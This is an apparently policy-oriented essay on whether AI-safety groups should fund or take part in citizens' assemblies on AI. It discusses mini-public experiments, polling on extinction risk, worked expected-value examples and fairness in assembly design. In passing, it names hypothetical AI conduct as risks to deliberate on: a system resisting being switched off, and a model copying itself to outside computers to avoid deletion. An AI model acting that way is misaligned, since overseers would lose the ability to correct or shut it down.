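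Companies do not always behave like this. *When the forum meets interest politics* (Hendriks, 2006) compared four cases and found that groups' responses ranged from cooperation to disruption. Groups were most likely to support a forum when the political context gave them a practical reason to take their case to the public. Safety advocates may have such a reason now that most Americans tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast. Companies that want to move faster have more reason to stay away, and, as Marshall showed, people who deride a jury beforehand can still quote it later.

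### Whether voters would notice or care

Voters have to hear about an assembly before it can change their minds. In the best experiment on their reactions, *Can the use of minipublics backfire?*, Van Dijk and Lefevere (2022) avoided this problem by giving all 3,102 participants in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, an article to read. In some versions of the invented story, a mini-public of 50 randomly selected citizens recommended two ways to spend 10 million euros on transport, and the government followed both recommendations, one or neither. In another, the government decided without a mini-public.

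When the government followed both of the mini-public's recommendations, people rated the process 0.64 points fairer on a seven-point scale than when it decided alone, and when it followed neither, they rated it 0.64 points less fair. Their willingness to accept the decision rose by 0.45 points in the first case and fell by 0.53 in the second. Trust in the government changed much less. Following only one of the two recommendations seems to have been slightly worse than not holding a mini-public.

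In the same experiment, even participants who got the transport policies they least wanted thought the process fairer when the government had followed the mini-public's advice, but they were not significantly more willing to accept the decision. Voters who fear extinction might likewise grant that an assembly was fair and still reject its dismissal of the danger. The analogy is loose, because people feel less strongly about bicycle lanes than about human survival, and the participants were older, better educated and more interested in politics than most Flemish people.

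The assembly's membership and the margin of its vote probably matter too. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien explain in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders are more supportive of a mini-public and its outcome when they see its members as people like themselves. *Empowered minipublics for democratic renewal* reports experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people were very reluctant to give mini-publics power and wanted large groups or large majorities as a safeguard. A vote of 23 to 17 dismissing extinction risk would therefore be much easier to discount than a vote of 90 to 10.

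A 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, offers a rough comparison. Signed by leading AI scientists and executives, the one-sentence statement said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* judges it the most successful effort of its kind at attracting public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings increased public interest in regulating AI. If a warning from so many famous people had little effect, the opposite conclusion from a group of unknown residents might not have much either, unless a group like Leading the Future paid to publicize it.

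### How an omission turns into a dismissal

An opponent can cite an assembly's omission of extinction risk as a dismissal if readers will accept it as one. A few small changes of wording can turn a true statement about the People's Panel into a false one, as in the invented claims below.

| Claim about the People's Panel | Is it accurate? |
|---|---|
| "Its seven recommendations do not mention extinction." | Yes |
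| "Extinction was not one of its priorities." | Only if "priorities" means the published list |
| "Its members were not worried about catastrophe." | No, they asked to hear more about AI as a weapon of mass destruction |
| "Ordinary people think extinction risk is nonsense." | No, and 11 people could not show this even if they had voted on it |

Honest praise can have a similar effect. Davies records that when the panel presented its list, Antony Walker of techUK, a trade association for technology companies, told the members that they had "really got down to the most important points". Walker said nothing against frontier safety, but someone who read only the list and his comment might conclude that catastrophe was not an important point.

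A poll has already been cited in a similar way. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey of 3,008 American voters. 27 per cent thought that AI was likely to cause human extinction, while only 6 per cent of all voters named AI as one of their top two issues. The 25 per cent in the title are the voters who thought extinction likely and did not name AI.

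"Don't care" is too strong, because a voter limited to two choices may pick the cost of living and health care and still care a great deal about a third problem. But the figures are still uncomfortable for safety advocates. If people who did not name AI made up 25 of the 27 points, only about 7 per cent of those who expected extinction named it, hardly more than among voters in general. Their belief seems to have had almost no effect on their political priorities, at least in early June.

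Even people who openly disagree with a warning about AI may not be dismissing the risk. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* examined people who rejected the Center for AI Safety's statement, which compares AI with pandemics and nuclear war. It notes that some may have objected to the comparison but still regarded AI as a large concern. In an older American poll by Rethink Priorities, only 4 per cent of people chose AI as the most likely cause of human extinction, while 42 per cent chose nuclear war. An opponent could cite this as "96 per cent don't fear AI", although respondents could name only one cause.

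### What a sponsor could say in reply

A safety group that had promised to respect the result could not easily attack its own assembly. Observers who suspected the group of biasing the process in its own favour would be unlikely to believe that the process was biased against the group. Rejecting the verdict might also annoy people who agree with the group. In the Flemish experiment, people rated the process as less fair when the government ignored the citizens, even if they liked what the government did instead. The effect might be smaller when a safety group rejects a verdict, but it would probably be in the same direction.

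The group could correct a misquotation at once without breaking any promise. If the assembly left extinction out, the group could publish the question, agenda and votes, and point out that nobody had voted on extinction.

A verdict that really does dismiss extinction risk is harder to answer. The group could still separate what the assembly showed about public opinion from what it showed about AI. It could say, "We paid for this assembly, and its members were not persuaded that extinction is a serious risk. We will stop claiming that the informed public is on our side. We still believe the danger is real, and here is the evidence. The members also voted by 82 to 18 for independent testing of new models, and we ask everyone who quotes their verdict to support that too." This last request would put some pressure on a company that cited the dismissal but opposed testing. It would not work if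 the assembly had also rejected testing.

Whether this reply kept the group's promise would depend on what the group had meant by "respect". If it had promised to publish the verdict and answer it with reasons, the reply would be enough. If it had promised to drop its campaign for a pause after a vote against one, it would have to do so, just as Moon let construction resume on his two reactors. But no sponsor can sensibly promise to believe what an assembly concludes about a matter of fact, and a group that seemed to promise this would look dishonest the first time it disagreed.

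## Whether to champion, fund, join or stay out

Safety advocates can champion an assembly by calling for one, fund one, join one that somebody else is running, or stay out. Joining usually means giving evidence or helping to write the briefings, because the members are chosen by lottery. Other people are already organising assemblies, so the case against championing them is weaker than it would be if none could happen without advocates' support.

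### Assemblies that will go ahead anyway

The coalition that Missions Publiques and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab launched in Paris in February 2025 has the most ambitious plans. Missions Publiques describes the goal as a continuous global consultation on AI and traces the idea to the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement. Democracy Without Borders' *Coalition launched at AI Summit to advance citizens’ perspectives* says the coalition wants to connect citizens' deliberation with decision-making bodies. Davies (2026), in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, reports that the coalition is planning deliberative polls in more than 100 countries. Even if only a quarter of these take place, politicians will have about 25 national results to quote.

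A warning that circulated online after the launch compared holding an assembly on AI now to holding a world climate assembly in the early 1970s. Such an assembly might have put air pollution first and left climate change for later, and people could have kept quoting its conclusions long after the science had moved on. The warning still came with advice to take part. It called for safety researchers to offer to speak, and to appear on television so that members who can request their own experts will think of them. It also called for donors to fund good explanatory videos that future members might happen to see.

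The same advice encouraged some well-read people to volunteer as members. An ordinary lottery makes this hard, since only people who receive a random invitation can volunteer. An open call would be easier to distort. If the Swiss organisers had found their 177 available volunteers through an open call and 20 safety advocates had also signed up, a random draw would have given the advocates about four of the 40 seats, and critics would have had good reason to complain.

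Connected by Data, which convened the People's Panel, is now interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track. This campaign aims to attach public deliberation to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which opened in July 2026. In the campaign's submission to the UN, Davies asks the organisers to identify questions that need wider public debate, invite assemblies around the world to discuss them, and take the results to the 2027 Dialogue. Davies also asks for a public role in checking whether governments keep their commitments, and for "docking points", such as slots on the main agenda. The University of Sheffield's *Putting People In The Lead of AI Governance at the UN* (2026) explains that docking points would link global institutions to community assemblies.

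Frontier risk has no guaranteed place in this plan. The submission's four priorities are countries' capacity to use and govern AI, AI's social and ethical effects, compatible rules between countries, and transparency and human oversight. Loss of control could fit under human oversight, especially as the proposed oversight would cover decisions made before a system's release, but someone would have to add it. In *A Citizens Track on AI Governance*, Davies does name safety among the things AI may fail to serve, along with human rights and sustainable development.

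According to the website of the Citizens' Track on AI, the campaign scheduled workshops in September 2026, online and in San Francisco and Washington, to design a toolkit for community assemblies. A safety researcher might reach more assemblies by writing a clear two-page briefing for that toolkit than by speaking at one assembly weekend.

The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a 2026 report that asks the UK government for a permanent citizens' assembly on AI and society. The report grew out of a one-day event for 99 people from government, the health service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public. Its other proposals covered skills, computing infrastructure, health data and responsibility for clinical mistakes. If a permanent assembly left out frontier risk in its first year, safety advocates could ask it to take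 up the subject in its second, which they couldn't do with a single event.

Landemore's proposed global consultation could have the longest-lasting effects. Landemore hopes that its final text would gain force over decades, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did, because governments and campaigners would cite it. Omitting frontier risk from that text would matter far more than omitting it from a county's rules on software.

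### What each choice can change

The choices differ in how much an advocate can influence and how much blame an unwelcome verdict brings.

| Choice | What the advocate can influence | What an unwelcome verdict costs the advocate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | Whether an assembly happens, and perhaps its remit | Some embarrassment, and much more after a promise to accept any verdict | Time and political favours |
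| Fund | Whether it happens, and its design until the convener takes over | The most, since a sponsor cannot easily disown the result | From tens of thousands of dollars to millions |
| Join | What members hear about frontier risk | Little blame, though opponents can still quote the verdict | A few days for each speaker, plus preparation |
| Stay out | Nothing | No blame for the verdict, but opponents may say that safety groups refused to make their case | Nothing |

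Groups that champion an assembly get less control over it than they may expect. Extinction Rebellion called for a climate assembly and got one whose remit excluded the target date the group wanted. A safety group that champions an assembly should therefore say which question it wants members to answer, and keep the right to criticise the question if organisers choose a different one. It should also promise no more than a reasoned response to the verdict.

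An organisation can easily champion a citizens' assembly and also join it. Funding and joining combine badly, because the assembly looks biased towards its sponsor if the sponsor's own staff give evidence. If a safety group pays, other organisations should supply the speakers on frontier risk.

### An example with invented values

Suppose a safety group is deciding whether to fund an assembly. It assigns +10 to an endorsement, in which members back action on frontier risk, −1 to an omission and −15 to a dismissal. A dismissal scores so low partly because opponents would quote the assembly against the group that funded it. The expected value of funding the assembly is the sum of these values, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome.

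| Outcome | Value | Cautious forecast | Hopeful forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement | +10 | 30% | 40% |
| Omission | −1 | 50% | 50% |
| Dismissal | −15 | 20% | 10% |
| Expected value | | −0.5 | +2 |

In the cautious forecast, endorsement adds 3 points, omission subtracts 0.5 and dismissal subtracts 3, for a total of −0.5. In the hopeful forecast, endorsement adds 4, omission subtracts 0.5 and dismissal subtracts 1.5, for a total of +2. The group should fund the assembly only if it thinks the hopeful forecast is close to right.

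If the chance of omission stays at 50 per cent, the group breaks even when endorsement has a 32 per cent chance and dismissal an 18 per cent chance. Those figures are two percentage points away from the cautious forecast, and nobody can predict an assembly that precisely. No lottery-selected group has yet considered extinction risk directly, so the past record is almost no help in estimating the chance of dismissal.

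The value assigned to an omission can also change the sign of the cautious forecast. If an omission does no harm and is worth 0, the forecast is zero. If omissions usually come with something useful, such as an audit body that could later test frontier models, and are worth +1, the forecast is +0.5. Two safety groups could therefore agree on every probability and still make opposite decisions, because one thinks a list of everyday concerns helps frontier safety and the other thinks it distracts from it. An omission from a global text of the kind Landemore wants is probably worse than −1.

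The assembly's endorsement might be worth less than 10 points. If the government weakens the assembly's recommendations, as France's did, and the group gains only 6 points, the hopeful forecast drops from +2 to +0.4.

The example also leaves out mixed verdicts, which may be common. Members might reject a pause but support compulsory testing. A group that mainly wants testing would count this as a success, while a group that exists to campaign for a pause might count it as a defeat.

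### Subtracting what would happen without the advocate

The expected values above treat a world without the group's assembly as worth zero, which is wrong if somebody else would hold one. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that another sponsor, with little interest in frontier risk, would organise an assembly, and that the chances of endorsement, omission and dismissal would be 10, 80 and 10 per cent. That assembly would be worth 1 − 0.8 − 1.5, or −1.3, so the value of doing nothing would be 60 per cent of that, or −0.78.

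If the group's assembly would replace the other one, funding it is now the better choice even on the cautious forecast, because −0.5 is 0.28 better than −0.78. If both assemblies would go ahead, the group's money doesn't prevent the other one, and funding is still worth −0.5. So a group should find out whether other sponsors would drop their plans, and consider what else the money could buy. If the same sum would bring 1 point when spent on safety research, that would be a better use of it than a gain of 0.28.

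The same subtraction makes joining look much better. Suppose the other sponsor's assembly is certain to happen, and a good speaker on frontier risk would change its chances of endorsement, omission and dismissal to 25, 60 and 15 per cent. The assembly would then be worth 2.5 − 0.6 − 2.25, or −0.35 points. It would still do more harm than good, but the speaker would improve the expected result by 0.95 points with a few days' work.

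In this example, the speaker also makes dismissal more likely, because members rarely dismiss a subject that nobody has raised. An endorsement is worth 11 points more than an omission, and a dismissal is worth 14 points less, so the speaker helps only if more than 56 per cent of the omissions that change become endorsements. Here the chance of omission falls by 20 percentage points, and 15 of those, or 75 per cent, go to endorsement.

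It is uncertain whether a real assembly would meet that standard. The polls on human survival and the English panel's wish to hear more give some reason to expect members to listen. But a speaker who exaggerates, or cannot answer an obvious objection, could easily be worse than having no speaker.

Joining is the easiest of the four choices to justify, because it takes little effort and the assembly will happen anyway. But an expert on extinction risk should stay out of an assembly on how a county should use chatbots, because they have nothing useful to tell the residents and would take time from the people who do. A safety group should also refuse if the organisers want its name on the programme but will not let assembly members ask about frontier risk, since its attendance would make the process look fairer than it was. It should publish its reasons before the assembly meets, so that nobody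 can mistake the refusal for a reaction to the verdict.

### What an informed refusal should teach

Safety advocates might learn from an unwelcome verdict, a benefit that the example leaves out. What they should learn depends on why members refused.

If members vote against a pause and the exit survey shows that most of them cannot explain why anyone thinks an AI system might resist being switched off, the advocates' message has failed, and they should first try explaining the danger differently. If most members can explain the argument, think the danger is serious and still vote no, the policy is more likely to be the problem. They may have thought that a pause would cost too much or that other countries would ignore it. The advocates could then consider a conditional pause or an international agreement.

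Assembly members might hear good speakers on both sides, be able to state the argument accurately, and still think it is wrong. This is the hardest case for advocates, who must then decide whether to become less sure that the danger is real.

Barnett thought such an exercise probably wouldn't change his mind, and a vote by non-specialists is weak evidence on a largely technical question. Different speakers might also have produced a different verdict.

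An assembly's dismissal of frontier risk can be weak evidence and still give an advocate reason to be less sure that the risk is serious. Suppose an advocate is 80 per cent sure that it is, and expects assemblies to dismiss it 15 per cent of the time if it is serious and 30 per cent of the time if it is not. In 100 such cases, the risk would be serious in 80, and assemblies would dismiss it in 12 of those. It would not be serious in the other 20, and assemblies would dismiss it in six of those. After a dismissal, the advocate should therefore be 12/18, or about 67 per cent, sure that the risk is serious. The verdict should leave the advocate's confidence unchanged only if members would dismiss the risk equally often whether or not it was serious.

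Unlike many specialists, members also have jobs and friendships that do not depend on the answer. People who have worked on one problem for years mostly talk to others who already agree that it is a problem. An objection that the invited researchers cannot answer matters whether it comes from a retired bus driver or another researcher.

Advocates should give the verdict more weight when it is about values. If members accept the researchers' estimate of the danger and decide that the benefits are worth the risk, the researchers cannot claim to know better how much people ought to value those benefits. They can still argue that the members undervalued people in other countries or future generations, who could not take part, but they would be arguing as citizens rather than as experts.

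Learning from a dismissal can change the result in the funding example. If the group would respond by abandoning a hopeless campaign and starting a better one, worth 6 points, the net loss from a dismissal falls from 15 points to 9. The cautious forecast is then 3 − 0.5 − 1.8, or +0.7. A group that would continue the same campaign after any verdict should leave out those 6 points, because it gains nothing from learning.

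A group could also learn most of this for less money by asking 20 people to spend a weekend with the draft briefing and speakers from both sides, and seeing what confuses them. The rehearsal would not attract press coverage, which is useful if it goes badly. The group should announce beforehand that it is a rehearsal and publish the result later, because a sponsor that holds private trials and publicises only the successful ones misleads people about public opinion.

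### Design choices and what they cost

Sponsors and champions can ask for a design that makes frontier risk harder to overlook. Each feature requires spending money, taking more time or giving up some control, and some make an unwelcome verdict more likely.

The remit is the most important choice. A question about acceptable risk might read, "What chance of a catastrophe from AI, if any, should society accept in return for its benefits, and who should decide?" Company leaders already make such judgments. Austin quotes Sam Altman's view that "some bad things happening" is acceptable in return for AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. The question would give citizens a chance to make it. It would also leave less time for jobs and privacy, so some members might feel as confined as the Snohomish County members who wanted to talk about data centres. Critics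 would complain that the question assumes there is a risk. The words "if any" do not fully address that complaint, so members should also be free to reply that the chance is too small to affect policy.

*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide* (August 2026) proposes limiting assemblies further, to setting values and reviewing institutions. It would keep technical incidents away from them, partly because members would need details that could be dangerous to share. A full account of how a model got round its safeguards, for instance, might help somebody repeat it. Assemblies would be less likely to dismiss the danger of extinction, because nobody would ask members how probable it is. But safety advocates would also lose the chance of an assembly confirming the danger. And members cannot sensibly say how much risk to accept without some idea of its size, so experts would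 still have to give them a range of estimates and explain why they disagree.

An assembly could review the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. Austin points out that the companies modelled it on the body through which American stockbroking firms regulate themselves. Unlike that body, the new authority does not answer to a government regulator. An assembly could not replace a regulator, since it has no inspectors and no power to demand documents. But it could ask once a year whether the authority had followed its own rules, provided that the companies agreed to answer.

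Conditional questions let people who disagree about the danger discuss the same policy. Members might consider what a government should do if independent testers found that a model could copy itself to outside computers and avoid deletion. Someone who thinks this will never happen can still answer. But people may agree too readily to expensive measures they never expect anyone to use. Conditional questions could also cover whether the decision to stop a dangerous model should belong to its developer, a national regulator or an international body. Frazier, who interviewed Tang about citizens' assemblies for Lawfare in October 2026, observes that demand for AI regulation has surged but that it is still unclear which kind people want and who should be in charge of it.

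A guaranteed hearing would give frontier risk and its critics a fixed place in the programme. In an assembly that meets for four six-hour days, a three-hour session would take an eighth of the time. Each side should choose its own speakers, just as each side in South Korea wrote its own chapter of the briefing book. If the technology companies refused to come, the convener could ask an academic to present their case and keep the safety speakers, rather than drop them as happened to the environmental groups in New South Wales. Of all these features, the hearing does the most to prevent the assembly from overlooking frontier risk by accident, but it also gives members the greatest opportunity to consider the risk and dismiss it.

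Under arm's-length governance, the sponsor pays for the assembly but has no further influence over it. Landemore and Tang's witness would have to be credible to every rival. A safety group that paid for an assembly alone would struggle to meet that standard, since it has a stake in the answer too. It could give the money to a foundation it does not control, or split the cost with a technology trade association. With shared funding, neither side could easily call the process rigged. But the safety group could not stop the organisers from choosing a remit it disliked, and the trade association might agree to pay only for a narrower question.

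Publishing minority views would show readers what the voting rule removed. The final report could include a proposal for a conditional pause that missed the threshold, along with its vote count, much as Snohomish County's report included proposals with "broad support". Opponents would benefit too, because the report would also have to include a statement calling extinction risk science fiction if 25 members wanted one.

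Surveys before and after deliberation would show whether members had become more or less worried about frontier risk, even if none of their recommendations mentioned it. They work best with a control group, as in the Norwegian study, but adding one raises the cost. Asking about extinction on the first morning could draw attention to it. Organisers can reduce this effect by including extinction in a long list of risks, or by asking only half the members beforehand.

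Several assemblies would give a more reliable picture than one. Suppose each of five independent assemblies has a 20 per cent chance of dismissing extinction risk. There is a 67 per cent chance that at least one does so, but only about a 6 per cent chance that three or more do. Opponents would therefore be more likely to get a headline they could use, but safety advocates would usually have other results to answer it with. The calculation is too optimistic if all five use the same briefing, because a mistake in it could mislead them all. Several assemblies could also show whether priorities differ between places. Landemore expects that a consultation could find more interest in privacy and precaution in the West, and more in development and control over data in Africa and India. Five assemblies would be too expensive for some groups, which could barely afford one.

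### When a safeguard steers the answer

A sponsor funds an assembly to get a result that people outside its own movement will believe. If it designs the assembly to get the answer it wants, it loses that credibility. A simple test of each design feature is whether the sponsor would accept it in an assembly that its opponents funded. The table applies this test.

| Feature | Fair version | Version that steers |
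|---|---|---|
| Remit | "What chance of catastrophe, if any, should society accept?" | "How should governments stop AI from causing extinction?" |
| Conditional question | A danger sign that testers could detect | A condition so extreme that only one answer is possible |
| Hearing | Critics choose their own speakers | The sponsor picks a weak critic |
| Funding | The sponsor cannot withdraw the money | The last payment depends on the final report |
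| Minority views | One threshold for all proposals, fixed beforehand | Only the minority views that the sponsor likes |
| Surveys | All questions and answers published | Only the questions on which worry increased |
| Several assemblies | All announced in advance, all results published | Five assemblies held, the best two publicised |

In the funding example, steering an assembly can make it less valuable than running it honestly. Suppose a slanted programme raises the chance of endorsement to 60 per cent, with a 35 per cent chance of omission and a 5 per cent chance of dismissal. If nobody noticed the slant, the assembly would be worth 6 − 0.35 − 0.75, or +4.9. But observers who suspect bias find a favourable verdict much less persuasive. If endorsement is worth only a third as much, the total falls to +0.9, below the +2 from an honest assembly in the hopeful forecast. A sponsor could gain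 from steering only by hiding it, which is difficult when the organiser publishes the agenda, briefings and funding.

Guaranteeing a hearing for frontier risk is a borderline case. Members need to hear about it if the remit is catastrophe, but if the remit is AI in general, a reserved session looks like special treatment, since bias, jobs and many other risks also have a claim to three hours. A convener could solve this by letting members choose most of the sessions and reserving a few, under the same rules, for the subjects experts consider most serious. A safety group should also consider how it would react if a technology company reserved three hours for the benefits of faster AI. It would have little to complain about if critics could reply in that session. Otherwise it would object, and technology companies could fairly object to a session on extinction with no critics.
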